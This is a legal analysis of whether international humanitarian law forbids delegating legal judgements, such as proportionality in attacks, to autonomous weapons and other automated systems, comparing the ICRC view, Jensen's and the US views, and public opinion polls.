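# International norms against delegating legal judgement to automated systems

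## What legal judgement is, and how international rules are made

A non-delegation rule is a legal rule that requires a human, not an automated system, to make a particular kind of legal judgement. Governments have argued about whether international law already contains such a rule for weapons, or should, since 2013, when the parties to a United Nations arms treaty took up autonomous weapon systems. Once someone activates them, these weapons identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Similar questions arise wherever a court or public authority uses software to help decide what the law requires of someone.

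A legal judgement applies a legal standard to particular facts, with legal consequences for someone. Commanders and judges both make such judgements.

### A commander and a judge

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets the law of war, asked a meeting of experts whether a commander may destroy a power station on the outskirts of a city. The station supplies homes, hospitals and an enemy command post in the crowded centre, where a direct strike on the post would kill too many civilians. The experts agreed that the commander has to count damage to empty houses near the station and the effects of a blackout on hospitals and drinking water. They disagreed about heating. Some would count its loss, particularly where people might freeze, while a couple warned against making too much of power cuts. One expert would have left out the general economic loss,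 and one saw no relevant harm in the loss of air conditioning, even in a very hot country.

Suppose the commander knows that the hospital has generators and a week's fuel, but not whether more fuel will arrive. The expert who raised this complication thought the harm had to count, but wondered how anyone could evaluate it. Even if the commander can estimate that the attack will cause ten to thirty deaths over the following month, the legal question remains whether those deaths are excessive compared with the advantage of silencing the command post.

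A judge is trying a driver who hit and killed a pedestrian. The judge hears evidence about the car's speed, the rain and the street lighting. The judge then has to decide whether the driving fell below the standard of a reasonably careful person, and whether any reasonable doubt remains.

Part of the work in both cases is finding facts, such as how many patients are in intensive care or how fast the car was going. These facts can be very hard to establish, but they do not depend on anyone's view of the law. Another part is applying fixed rules, which leave little to weigh once the facts are known. The limit on the road was 50 kilometres an hour and the car was doing 62, so the driver was speeding. The commander's state has renounced anti-personnel mines, so the commander may not lay them around the power station. The last part is applying an open standard, a term such as "excessive" or "reasonable".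 This requires weighing things that share no unit of measurement, and two competent people with the same facts may disagree without either having made a mistake.

Applying a fixed rule is a legal judgement too, but the argument about machines is mostly about open standards. In practice the tasks overlap. Deciding whether a school is a "military objective" takes judgement as well as facts, because the definition requires the building to make an "effective contribution" to military action. Numbers can also obscure the use of a standard. Armed forces use collateral damage estimation methods to forecast civilian harm, and the ICRC's experts were warned not to misread the apparent precision of these methods, because harm that nobody can estimate precisely still counts if the commander expects it. Even when a system's output is presented as a simple count, it may depend on an earlier judgement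 about what should be counted.

### Four arrangements, and where delegation begins

A machine can play a part in either decision in four ways. It may provide information, as when a sensor counts the people near the power station or a program reconstructs the car's speed. It may recommend "strike" or "guilty" to a human who formally makes the decision; such software is called a decision-support system. It may decide subject to veto, so that the strike goes ahead or the verdict stands unless a human intervenes in time, or it may decide alone.

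Delegation means letting a system's output settle a legal judgement without a human making that judgement. Using a system to inform a human is therefore not delegation, as long as the human really makes the judgement. Delegation is complete when the output alone settles a case that no human has considered at any stage.

Recommendation and veto are harder to classify because they depend on what the human does. An officer makes the judgement by reading the recommendation, looking at the evidence and weighing the deaths against the advantage, even if the officer agrees with the machine every time. Signing the order because the software usually turns out right is not enough. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI list human over-reliance among the risks of decision-support systems, alongside the unreliability of the systems themselves. A veto is worse in one respect, because silence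 counts as assent. If the machine produces forty decisions in an hour and the supervisor has time to weigh ten, the other thirty take effect without a human having weighed them.

A person can also set a weapon's parameters in advance. Suppose an officer releases a weapon to search a stretch of desert for two hours and destroy any air-defence radar it finds. The officer has studied the area, expects no civilians in it, and judges that destroying any such radar is worth the small remaining risk. From then on the weapon compares signals with a target profile, a stored description of what it may attack. The officer has applied an open standard and turned the result into a fixed rule, which the machine applies. In the second hour, a convoy of refugees stops beside one of the radars. Nobody has specifically judged whether the deaths of these refugees would be excessive, and it is an open question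 whether the officer's earlier judgement covered them.

Neither "delegation" nor "human judgement" fully describes this. Legislatures do something similar when they set a speed limit, which turns an earlier judgement about reasonable driving into a number, and we don't usually say they have delegated that judgement. But if an earlier judgement were always enough, a sufficiently broad instruction given on the first day of a war could count as human judgement for every attack in it.

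States have not agreed on how far in advance of an attack the legal assessment can be made. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, maps government and expert positions. The dominant view it found was that no time limit can be fixed in the abstract. The more changeable the surroundings and the more likely the presence of civilians, the closer the assessment must come to the use of force. Some states and experts go further and hold that a human must keep evaluating while the weapon operates and be able to call off the attack. Others reply that the law demands only the precautions that are feasible at the time. Even those who hold that no weapon may assess proportionality once deployed rely on some judgement in advance, because they conclude that the user must make that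 assessment before the attack. The disagreement is therefore largely over how long an advance judgement remains valid and how specific it has to be.

The law does not define when an attack starts, which makes this harder to settle. If the attack in the desert began when the officer activated the weapon, the officer judged that attack, but if it began only when the weapon selected a radar, the officer's judgement came before there was an attack to judge. The United States argued in 2019 that merely activating a weapon system might not constitute an attack. The CCW's amended protocol on mines supports the earlier starting point, because it treats placing a mine as using it, and Boulanin and colleagues think activation is probably the closest equivalent for an autonomous weapon.

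### The rules on attacks

The commander's duties come from international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict. Its main treaty on attacks is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the 1949 Geneva Conventions and applies to conflicts between states and to certain wars of national liberation. Three of its articles matter most here, and this report uses the text that the United Nations reproduces.

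Article 48 contains the rule of distinction, which requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants and between civilian objects and military objectives. They may direct operations only against military objectives. Neighbouring articles define who and what is protected. Civilians lose their protection "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", and a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

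Under the proportionality rule in Article 51, an attack is indiscriminate, and so forbidden, if it may be expected to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The article gives no ratio or method of calculation. The test is the harm that could be expected beforehand, so the number of people an attack actually kills does not determine whether it was lawful. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* collects declarations to this effect that several states made when they joined. Austria declared that the information actually available when a commander decides is determinative. Australia added that "military advantage" means the advantage from the attack considered as a whole, and that it includes the security of the attacking forces. The drafters of these declarations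 did not have to consider whose information counts when a weapon's sensors register a convoy and no human sees the feed.

Article 57, on precautions, opens with a duty of constant care to spare civilians. Those who "plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and must choose weapons and tactics with the aim of avoiding, or at least minimising, civilian harm. They must also refrain from launching an attack they can expect to be disproportionate. "Feasible" is another open standard, which CCW protocols define as "practicable or practically possible" given all the circumstances, including military ones. If it becomes apparent during an attack that the target is not a military one, or that the civilian harm will be excessive, the attack must stop. The article specifies who must verify, choose and refrain, but not who must notice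 a change during the attack.

### Who has to obey, and why

A treaty binds the states that consent to it. A state normally has to ratify a treaty after signing it, or accede if it did not sign, and may attach reservations where the treaty allows them. Protocol I has 175 parties, including China, Russia, Ukraine, France and the United Kingdom. Andorra, the most recent, acceded in June 2025 and became bound six months later. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed in 1977 but have never ratified. India, Israel and Türkiye are not on the Dutch Treaty Database's list. Several of the states whose use of military AI matters most therefore have no treaty obligation under Articles 48, 51 and 57.

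States that have not joined Protocol I are still bound by many of its rules, because much of the Protocol is also customary international law. Custom is unwritten law that arises when states generally act in a certain way and accept that the law requires them to (*opinio juris*). Once formed, a customary rule binds even states that never signed a treaty, with a narrow exception, on the usual view, for a state that objected persistently while the rule was forming. The ICRC spent nearly a decade collecting practice from around the world before it published a study of customary IHL in 2005. The study identified 161 rules and found that 135 of them, including proportionality, apply in civil wars as well as in wars between states (Maritano 2025, *Twenty years on*; Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck 2012, *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*, a chapter of the study). Treaty and custom do not overlap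 completely. Protocol I forbids reprisals against civilians, and the study found that custom does too, but Völkerrechtsblog's *Beyond Headcounts* disputes that finding because the practice of the militarily capable states has not converged on such a ban.

General principles of law are the least familiar of the three sources. The Statute of the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, lists them beside treaties and custom. The classic examples are rules that national legal systems share, such as that a court may not try the same matter twice between the same parties and that nobody may judge their own cause. International courts use general principles mainly to fill gaps. To establish one, a lawyer compares national legal systems and asks whether the principle can also apply between states, which is different from surveying what armies do. Lawyers still dispute whether general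 principles can also arise within international law itself, without a basis in national law. Comparing national legal systems would be a natural way to try to establish a principle that only a human may convict a human.

A political pledge creates no legal obligation, so a state that breaks one does not violate international law or owe reparation, though it may lose trust or face criticism. States can therefore agree to pledges quickly and leave them easily. Pledges can later serve as legal evidence of what states accept, but a pledge that a government calls voluntary is poor evidence of *opinio juris*. The guiding principles on autonomous weapons that governments endorsed in 2019 are political pledges. One of them is that "Human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained". Boulanin and colleagues point out that this principle concerns who answers for a decision.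 It does not settle how far a human may rely on a machine in making that decision.

### The forum in Geneva

Those principles came out of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties. States attach protocols to it on particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The CCW decides by consensus, so a single party can block a decision that all the others support.

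Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the subject's history in this forum. Informal meetings of experts ran from 2014 to 2016. The parties then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, the GGE, which first met in November 2017 and is also open to states outside the treaty, international organisations and campaign groups. Governments have proposed four outcomes to it: a binding instrument, a political declaration, a non-binding compilation of existing law and good practice, or no further action, on the ground that IHL is already clear enough. The group has struggled to reach consensus. The round of talks that began in 2020 closed in April 2021 without an agreed substantive report, and later in 2021 the group could not agree on how to record its conclusions. Its mandate for 2024 and 2025 was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which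 left open whether the result would be a treaty or a pledge. In November 2026 governments agreed to start developing international rules and gave experts two years to draft a text, again without deciding whether it would be legally binding, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

The options reflect different views of what the law is for. Some hold that IHL already reserves legal judgement to humans, because its rules on attacks call for evaluations that only people can make. Others hold that IHL regulates outcomes, so armed forces may use any combination of people and machines whose effects stay within the law. Advocates of a new instrument think states should set out the human role explicitly, whichever reading is right. Some would extend the rule beyond the battlefield, to the judge in the driver's trial and the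 official who decides on a benefit or a visa.

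## The view that the law of war already reserves legal judgement to humans

The ICRC has made the fullest case that IHL already contains a non-delegation rule for attacks. Its position paper on autonomous weapons came out in October 2025 and was reissued that December with an executive summary. If the ICRC is right, a commander who lets a weapon determine whether an attack is lawful breaks the law today, whatever the talks in Geneva produce.

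### The argument from the rules on attacks

The ICRC argues that states and armed groups are abstractions, so they can apply IHL only through people's decisions. Some rules explicitly place duties on people, as Article 57 of Additional Protocol I does on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". An autonomous weapon, like a rifle, cannot owe such a duty. The ICRC also rejects describing an autonomous weapon as making a "decision", because a human always decides to launch it.

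Duties under the law of war call for judgement in context. A civilian who steals weapons from an army base to sell them keeps their protection from attack, while one who steals them for the enemy is taking part in hostilities and loses that protection for as long as the participation lasts. A camera might record the same thing in both cases. Surrender also has no agreed sign. France and Belgium are among the states that take a white flag to mean surrender, whereas Canada and the United States take it as an offer to talk. The ICRC argues that nobody can reduce such assessments to numerical values and write them into a target profile.

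It concludes that the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must determine whether the attack is lawful. They remain accountable for these determinations, "which cannot be delegated to machine processes". Machines may still perform technical tasks, but a human has to judge whether an object is a military objective and whether the machine performs its tasks well enough for the attack to comply with the law.

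The view's weak point is its inference that, because a duty is addressed to people, only people may make the judgements it requires. Tax law addresses the taxpayer, who may still let software do the sums. The ICRC needs its point about context to close this gap, and that point is partly a claim about technology. It writes that the meaning of a soldier's gesture "can only be reliably assessed by humans". If machines could one day read gestures reliably, the argument would depend much more on the wording of the rules, and the law professor Eric Jensen reads Article 57 as requiring precautions without requiring a human to take them.

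The ICRC cites two statements by governments in support of its view. In 2019 the GGE stated that "human judgement is essential" to ensure that the use of these weapons complies with international law. In 2022 a joint statement by 70 states at the UN stressed the need for human "control, judgment and involvement" for the same purpose. Both statements present human judgement as a means of securing compliance, so a government could endorse them and still think that the law would permit a machine that complied better without human judgement. In its summary of the paper, the ICRC acknowledges that states disagree about which limits follow from existing IHL, and gives this as a reason for wanting a new treaty as well.

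### Judging every strike in advance

The user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. If a human must determine whether each strike is lawful, they have to do so before activating the weapon. The ICRC therefore requires users to satisfy themselves that "any and all possible strikes" will comply with IHL, whoever or whatever triggers them, across the whole area and for the whole time the weapon is active. Users must allow for every relevant and reasonably foreseeable change in circumstances. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under strict limits on targets, area and time, because they reduce the number of things that can happen.

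Two missions with invented numbers show the difference. Each uses a single-warhead loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until its sensors detect something that matches its target profile, then dives on it.

In the first mission, an officer sends the munition over 20 square kilometres of salt flat for one hour to search for the signal of one type of air-defence radar. Surveillance has found two such radars, their crews and nobody else. The nearest village is 30 kilometres away, and no civilian transmitter in range gives off a similar signal. The munition can hit the first radar, hit the second, or find nothing and disable itself. The officer can judge each of these outcomes before launch. A radar is a military objective by its nature, so it is unlikely to become a civilian object within the hour, and destroying it will probably be about as useful at the end of the hour as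 at the start. A lorry from the village could drive in, but the officer can foresee this and watch the only track.

In the second case, the officer sends the munition to spend twelve hours searching 600 square kilometres for a model of lorry that the enemy uses to move troops. About 50,000 people live in the area. They own 200 lorries of this model, and the enemy borrows up to 40 of them at a time, usually for a few hours.

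If the officer divides each mission into square kilometres and quarter-hours, the first has 20 × 4 = 80 combinations of place and time, and the second has 600 × 48 = 28,800. One judgement covers the 80 because they are nearly all alike. The 28,800 are harder to judge, both because there are more of them and because they differ. A lorry that carries soldiers at eight in the morning may carry vegetables at eleven, when it is a civilian object again. Destroying a full troop lorry may be proportionate on an empty road but disproportionate outside a school. If the fighting stops in the afternoon, destroying it may bring no military advantage. Even if a strike would be lawful in 95 per cent of the combinations, it would be unlawful in the other 1,440, and the officer cannot exclude these in advance because they depend on events that have not happened yet.

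The assessment fails first on distinction, since the munition recognises a shape and at least 160 of the 200 lorries with that shape are in civilian use at any moment. In a similar example from the ICRC, a weapon meant for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over instead attacks trucks full of fleeing civilians. The ICRC would class an attack on troop carriers as indiscriminate if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger strikes. Targeting tanks instead of lorries would largely solve this problem, but a tank can be parked beside a block of flats, so the officer would also have to keep the munition away from the towns, shorten the mission, or arrange for someone to watch and call off a strike.

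The strictness of this requirement depends on what counts as one attack. No commander can rule out every accident, since a bus can turn a corner while an artillery shell is in the air. The test under IHL is what harm an attacker could expect, and the ICRC likewise limits the user's duty to foreseeable changes. Someone defending the second mission, which targets tanks, might therefore argue that the expected civilian harm over the twelve hours is small compared with the expected advantage. This argument fails under the ICRC's position, which treats each engagement as a separate attack that must be lawful by itself. The ICRC allows an exception where strikes belong to one concerted operation, such as destroying an air-defence system radar by radar. An attacker may then weigh the advantage of each strike in light of the whole operation, provided the operation has defined limits.

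The ICRC also holds that each of these attacks begins at activation. One of its reasons is that humans must make the legal assessment and can make it only before activation. This reason assumes that a human must make the assessment, which an opponent denies. The comparison with the CCW's rules on mines is better evidence because states have already accepted those rules.

Article 57's duty to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful gives this view firmer support. The ICRC argues that because this duty continues after launch, instructions given beforehand cannot be a sufficient precaution by themselves. Users also cannot excuse a failure to intervene by saying that their weapon was too fast. If it was feasible to use another weapon that would have allowed a final check or a warning to civilians, the law may have required them to use it. This part of the argument does not require a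 theory of what machines can understand, but it depends on what counts as "feasible". An army that has lost radio contact with its drones will often say that intervention was not feasible.

According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships. Most of these weapons operate only where civilians are absent or kept out, and a human supervises almost all of them. The ICRC's reading of the law would therefore not prohibit most existing uses, though it sees armed forces moving towards a wider range of targets and situations. It is much more pessimistic about weapons that target people, whose status can change within seconds when they are wounded or surrender. It finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which such a weapon would not carry a significant risk of violating the law.

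### Someone to hold responsible

Supporters of this view also argue from accountability, a point the ICRC mostly left out of its position paper. Protocol I makes it a war crime to launch an indiscriminate attack knowing that it will cause excessive civilian losses, and a prosecutor has to prove that knowledge. The officer who released a weapon over the desert did not know that a convoy of refugees would stop beside a radar. The weapon's sensors may have detected the vehicles, but a weapon cannot have a guilty mind or stand trial. Its programmers wrote a general target profile, perhaps years earlier. Lawyers call this a responsibility gap. Supporters argue that if the law is meant to hold someone responsible for an unlawful attack, it must also be meant to ensure that someone has judged whether the attack was lawful.

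In a statement to the GGE on 1 September 2026, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts*, Bonnie Docherty of the campaign group Human Rights Watch urged governments to keep a passage on oversight by a "responsible chain of command" in their draft. This oversight is meant to ensure that a human can assess whether the use of a weapon complies with legal obligations.

Yet people can be held responsible for an attack without having judged the particular strike. A state answers for the conduct of its armed forces even when no individual is guilty of a crime. Commanders can be guilty of crimes they failed to prevent. Depending on the offence, a court could also ask whether the officer was reckless to release the weapon near a route that refugees might use. The officer would then be answering for their own decision to release it.

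A government could go further and name one officer to answer for everything a weapon does. Someone would then be formally responsible, but the officer could be punished for judgements they never made, which criminal law generally tries to avoid. The argument from accountability is therefore a good reason to require enough human judgement before launch for blame to be fair. It gives much less support to the claim that a human must judge every strike. A responsibility gap would be undesirable, but that does not prove that existing law forbids one.

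### The Martens Clause and public opinion

The other supporting argument comes from the Martens clause. Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate to the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, drafted it to break a deadlock in the negotiations. It covered cases that the new treaty on land warfare did not mention. Protocol I contains a modern version, which Staiano quotes in a study of the clause. In cases that treaties do not cover, this version protects civilians and combatants through principles of law based on custom, humanity and "the dictates of public conscience".

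In *Heed the Call* (2018), Human Rights Watch argued that the Martens Clause applies to fully autonomous weapons because no international law specifically addresses them. Campaigners can then cite opinion polls as evidence of the public conscience. *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) reports an online survey of 20,505 adults in 28 countries, which Ipsos conducted for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. On average, 61 per cent opposed using the weapons and 21 per cent supported it. Of those opposed, 53 per cent worried that the weapons would be unaccountable.

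Three American polls from early 2026 also found a preference for human involvement, though its size varied with the question. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults online on 25 February for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank. In ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), 79 per cent said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. Democrats and Republicans were equally likely to agree. But 75 per cent also thought AI was not yet reliable enough to make unsupervised life-or-death decisions in war, so some respondents might change their minds if it improved. And 71 per cent wanted the United States to research and develop AI-controlled weapons even if it chose not to deploy them.

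Less than two weeks later, the same firm asked 2,200 adults similar questions for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. In the resulting *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 75 per cent agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve "meaningful human judgment" and not be left entirely to AI. This was easy to agree with, since the only alternative mentioned was leaving everything to the machine. In response to a separate question, 57 per cent disagreed that AI weapons should *ever* be allowed to decide on their own to take a life, while 29 per cent agreed.

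Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a stronger method. In March, live interviewers telephoned a random sample of 1,397 adults. Of these, 51 per cent opposed the military using AI to select targets and 36 per cent supported it, though the question did not specify whether a human would approve the targets. Another result suggests that people want a human involved for reasons beyond accuracy. Even if an AI tool had been proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, 81 per cent would still want both to read theirs, and only 3 per cent would rely on the AI alone. But some of the 81 per cent may have thought that two readers would make fewer mistakes than one.

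International evidence makes the public conscience harder to describe. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 internet users, 1,000 in each of nine countries, conducted between late January and early March. Respondents rated their agreement with the statement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). They also rated how appropriate it would be to use an AI-controlled defence system that finds and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention. The table gives the average answers.

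| Country | Machines should never decide on life and death without human control | Autonomous defence system is appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 6.13 | 3.89 |
| Germany | 6.17 | 4.15 |
| Finland | 6.12 | 4.22 |
| United States | 6.05 | 4.31 |
| France | 6.12 | 4.42 |
| Italy | 6.14 | 4.65 |
| Spain | 6.09 | 4.87 |
| China | 5.49 | 4.98 |
| Taiwan | 5.71 | 5.06 |

People in all nine countries agreed strongly with the principle, but the average rating for the weapon fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain. The weapon was still the least popular of the six military uses of AI in the survey, and respondents who objected to lethal autonomy on principle were less willing to accept it. Belief in the benefits of AI predicted their answers about four times as strongly as that objection did. The averages may somewhat overstate acceptance, because people with stronger objections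 were more likely to give no rating for any of the six uses. In France, 28.5 per cent of respondents felt unable to assess any of them. The question also described a defensive system, and an offensive one might have been less popular. The survey did not cover Russia, Israel, India or Ukraine.

The polls are good evidence that most people, at least in the countries surveyed, dislike a machine deciding alone to kill. They are much weaker evidence of what people think about legal judgement, because none of the questions above covered who should weigh civilian harm against military advantage, or how much a human must understand before approving a strike. Many of the people who want a human to make the final decision would be satisfied if an officer approved a machine's recommendation after two seconds, even though the officer may not have made a legal judgement.

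Even a clear public conscience would have uncertain legal force. Paulina Rob, a researcher in Cologne, sorts interpretations of the Martens Clause in *Study 2.0 Featuring the Martens Clause*, published by Articles of War. On the narrow interpretations, the clause serves mainly as a reminder that custom still binds states where treaties are silent, or as a warning against treating every gap in the law as permission. Broader interpretations use it to read unclear rules in a humanitarian way, or to relax the tests for finding a customary rule. The broadest treats humanity and public conscience as sources of law in their own right. Rob points out that on all these interpretations the clause is a rule about finding and interpreting law, and does not directly regulate a commander's conduct. The ICRC left the clause out of its 2005 study of customary law on the ground that it was not "developed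 in sufficient detail".

The International Court of Justice considered the Martens Clause in 1996, when it advised the UN on nuclear weapons. The United Kingdom argued that the clause could not make these weapons illegal without a separate customary rule against them. Judge Shahabuddeen, in dissent, treated the principles of humanity and public conscience as a source of law. The Court affirmed that the clause still applied, and took it to confirm that humanitarian law covers nuclear weapons. But even with the clause, the Court could not conclude whether using them would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence.

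The narrow interpretations would give the polls almost no role. A philosopher explained on the ICRC's blog (2017) that, on such a view, the dictates of public conscience are found in customary law itself. A non-delegation rule would then need the usual proof of what states do and accept as law. On the broadest interpretation, public revulsion could in principle prohibit a weapon before anyone had built it. That is why Evans, in the *Hofstra Law Review*, called the clause a "tenuous but discernible threat" to autonomous weapons.

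The interpretive use of the clause, which falls between these two, is the most plausible way for it to help the ICRC. If the words "those who plan or decide upon an attack" leave it unclear whether a machine may make the legal assessment, the clause is a reason to prefer the reading that keeps a human in charge. Governments can also give public conscience a practical role without settling the dispute. New Zealand considers it when reviewing new weapons, as Articles of War's *Inclusion of Quasi-Legal Considerations* notes, although there is no fixed account of what public conscience requires.

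## The view that the law of war regulates outcomes, not who decides

Other lawyers read the same articles and find no requirement that a human make the judgements in them. On their reading, IHL limits what armed forces may attack and how much civilian harm they may cause, and it requires certain checks beforehand, but it leaves them free to choose who or what does the checking.

In November 2012, Human Rights Watch called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, partly because it thought they could not meet legal standards. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) replied with an early version of this view in *Out of the Loop*, arguing that critics underestimated how far existing law would control these weapons. In their view, customary law would already forbid some conceivable designs outright and severely limit others, and the rest would be unlawful only when someone used them unlawfully. They also thought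 a ban premature because no such weapon had got past the design stage. That point is now dated, as the philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) describes broad use of increasingly autonomous systems in Ukraine in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, but the legal argument does not depend on it.

The ICRC could accept nearly all of this and still hold that existing law requires a human to make each legal judgement. Jensen (2020) disputes that claim directly in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*.

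### Article 57, clause by clause

Jensen argues that the rules on precautions "prescribe a particular analysis that must be completed", and that machines may one day complete it at least as well as people. He accepts that machines lacked human-like judgement when he wrote. His argument is about what the law would allow if they could complete the analysis.

The article opens with the duty of constant care, which covers military operations generally and so already applies to a driverless supply lorry. An army fulfils the duty by designing the lorry to avoid people and buildings. Jensen sees no reason why an army could not also fulfil it through the design of a weapon.

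Protocol I also places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". At the conference that drafted it, the Swiss delegation complained that these words might give junior officers responsibility that belonged to their superiors. Afghanistan, Austria, the Netherlands and Sweden had similar worries. But most delegations wanted a single provision for every situation, including close combat, where a junior officer may have to decide alone. Jensen infers that the phrase spreads responsibility along the whole chain of command. He applies it to whoever orders an autonomous weapon into battle, and would include the people who develop, review and approve the weapon. He concludes that there is no accountability gap.

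He supports this with a scenario from the researcher Merel Ekelhof, in which an F-16 pilot bombs an enemy position in poor visibility. The pilot relies on a briefing, the aircraft's computer and the weapon's guidance system, and makes no legal analysis. Such attacks are routine, but in Ekelhof's scenario a targeting cell that includes a lawyer has already reviewed the target. The pilot relies on other people's legal judgement, so the scenario doesn't show that an attack can do without one.

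Those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target. Jensen considers whether a machine can tell a soldier from a civilian to be largely a technical question, which states should answer in the legal review they carry out before adopting a weapon. He finds nothing specific to autonomy in the duty to choose weapons and tactics that minimise civilian harm, since it applies equally to swords, drones and robots.

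Jensen's discussion of proportionality relies on the international lawyer Masahiro Kurosaki. Courts and commentators usually judge proportionality by asking what a reasonable military commander would have thought of the attack. Kurosaki agrees that the rule developed through this standard, but denies that the rule is "intrinsically tied" to the judgement of commanders. He describes the law's human-centred approach as "merely a product of the history" of the subject, and thinks lawyers should explore an alternative.

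The duty to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful has always had practical limits, since nobody can recall a fired shell. Jensen would require an autonomous weapon to be able to cancel an attack in response to new evidence from its own sensors or elsewhere. Such a weapon might comply with the duty better than artillery does. The article's last relevant clause requires an attacker choosing between targets of similar military advantage to pick the one that endangers civilians least. Jensen concedes that this choice "inherently requires judgment", but thinks machines could help with it because they can watch for longer and combine more data.

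Jensen also quotes an objection that he never fully answers. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian points out that the law's terms may be deliberately vague, so that a decision can take account of context and people can contest it later. A system that learns from examples needs precise labels, which may not exist for a term such as "excessive". Jensen replies that no state may field a weapon that cannot apply the rule, but somebody still has to certify that the weapon can. A reviewer could compare the machine's verdicts with those of experienced commanders, but commanders disagree among themselves, and the standard would still come from human judgement.

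### What states have accepted

Jensen also argues that states have not agreed to a duty of human judgement. He writes that the parties to the CCW "have not acknowledged" that the law requires human involvement in selecting and engaging targets, though he records that Greece and Germany think it requires some human control. The United Kingdom told the GGE in 2019 that direct human involvement in every detailed action might be neither practical nor desirable. That year Paul Ney, the Pentagon's General Counsel, said that treaties on the law of war "do not seek to enhance 'human control' as such".

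Jensen is right that there was no consensus, but a summary of the discussions in the CCW Group of Governmental Experts (2019) suggests more opposition to his view than he does. Many delegations stressed that only humans can comply with IHL, and many stressed that human judgement is central to applying it. One view was that this judgement must be made close to the time of the attack. The lack of agreement therefore should not be treated as a rejection of the ICRC's reading.

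The statement that only humans can comply with IHL doesn't settle the matter either, because the United States says much the same thing.

### The American version, and where it leaves the ICRC

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a United States working paper for the GGE, holds that individual people must ensure compliance with the rules on attacks, whatever weapon they use. On this account, the weapon itself need not "make legal determinations". Homing missiles, for example, have never had to determine whether their targets were military objectives. The law requires that people be able to use the weapon in a way that respects distinction, and forbids them to use it where they expect excessive civilian harm.

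The American government's position is more modest than Jensen's. He and Kurosaki envisage a machine that applies the proportionality rule itself. Under the American position, a human applies the rule when deciding whether to use the weapon, so the machine doesn't have to.

The Pentagon's Law of War Manual has the same starting point. The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019) quotes the Manual, as updated in 2016, on distinction, proportionality and precautions. Each quoted rule begins with the word "Combatants". The Pentagon issued a third update in July 2023, which the Department of Defense's *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual* summarises. The update expanded the guidance on establishing that a target is lawful, and described a duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information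 indicates otherwise. Caroline Krass, then the Pentagon's General Counsel, cautioned that the Manual does not necessarily reflect the views of the whole government. The working papers are therefore better evidence of the official position, which has not obviously changed. In a 2024 submission to the UN, the United States again held that IHL already provides the applicable framework.

The 2019 paper explains how a commander can comply with the law of war without knowing which specific targets a weapon will hit. Suppose a commander activates a system that shoots down incoming rockets. The commander intends to hit rockets, has evidence that the system reliably hits only those, and judges that the risk to civilians from switching it on is not excessive. The United States compares this with laying anti-tank mines, which an army may lawfully do without having a particular tank in mind.

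The paper also considers an operator who relies on a machine's assessment that something is a military objective. Whether this is reasonable depends on how often the machine mistakes civilian objects for military ones, whether other information supports its assessment, and how urgent the decision is. A low error rate is not enough, because the share of flagged objects that are civilian also depends on how many civilian objects are present. For example, a hypothetical system might recognise 95 per cent of military lorries and wrongly flag 1 per cent of civilian ones. On a front line with 200 military lorries and 20 civilian ones, it would flag about 190 lorries, almost all of them military. In a town with 20 military lorries and 1,000 civilian ones, it would flag 19 military lorries and 10 civilian ones, so about a third of the lorries it flagged would be unlawful targets.

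Wood reaches a similar conclusion about the rule of distinction, which limits what people may do with weapons. A weapon's inability to tell a civilian from a soldier does not by itself violate the rule, since no bomb can tell them apart either. A system's weaknesses limit where a commander may lawfully use it. In Wood's view, a crude anti-tank weapon may be lawful in a desert battle between uniformed armies, while a much better one may be unlawful in a city.

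The ICRC agrees with much of this. It also holds that a weapon cannot owe a legal duty, and its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2025), the position paper behind its reading of Article 57, calls the existing rules "technology neutral". But the ICRC disagrees with the United States about what a human must determine before launch. The ICRC holds that the user must be satisfied that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, while the United States holds that the user must be satisfied that the weapon is reliable enough and that the expected harm from using it is not excessive.

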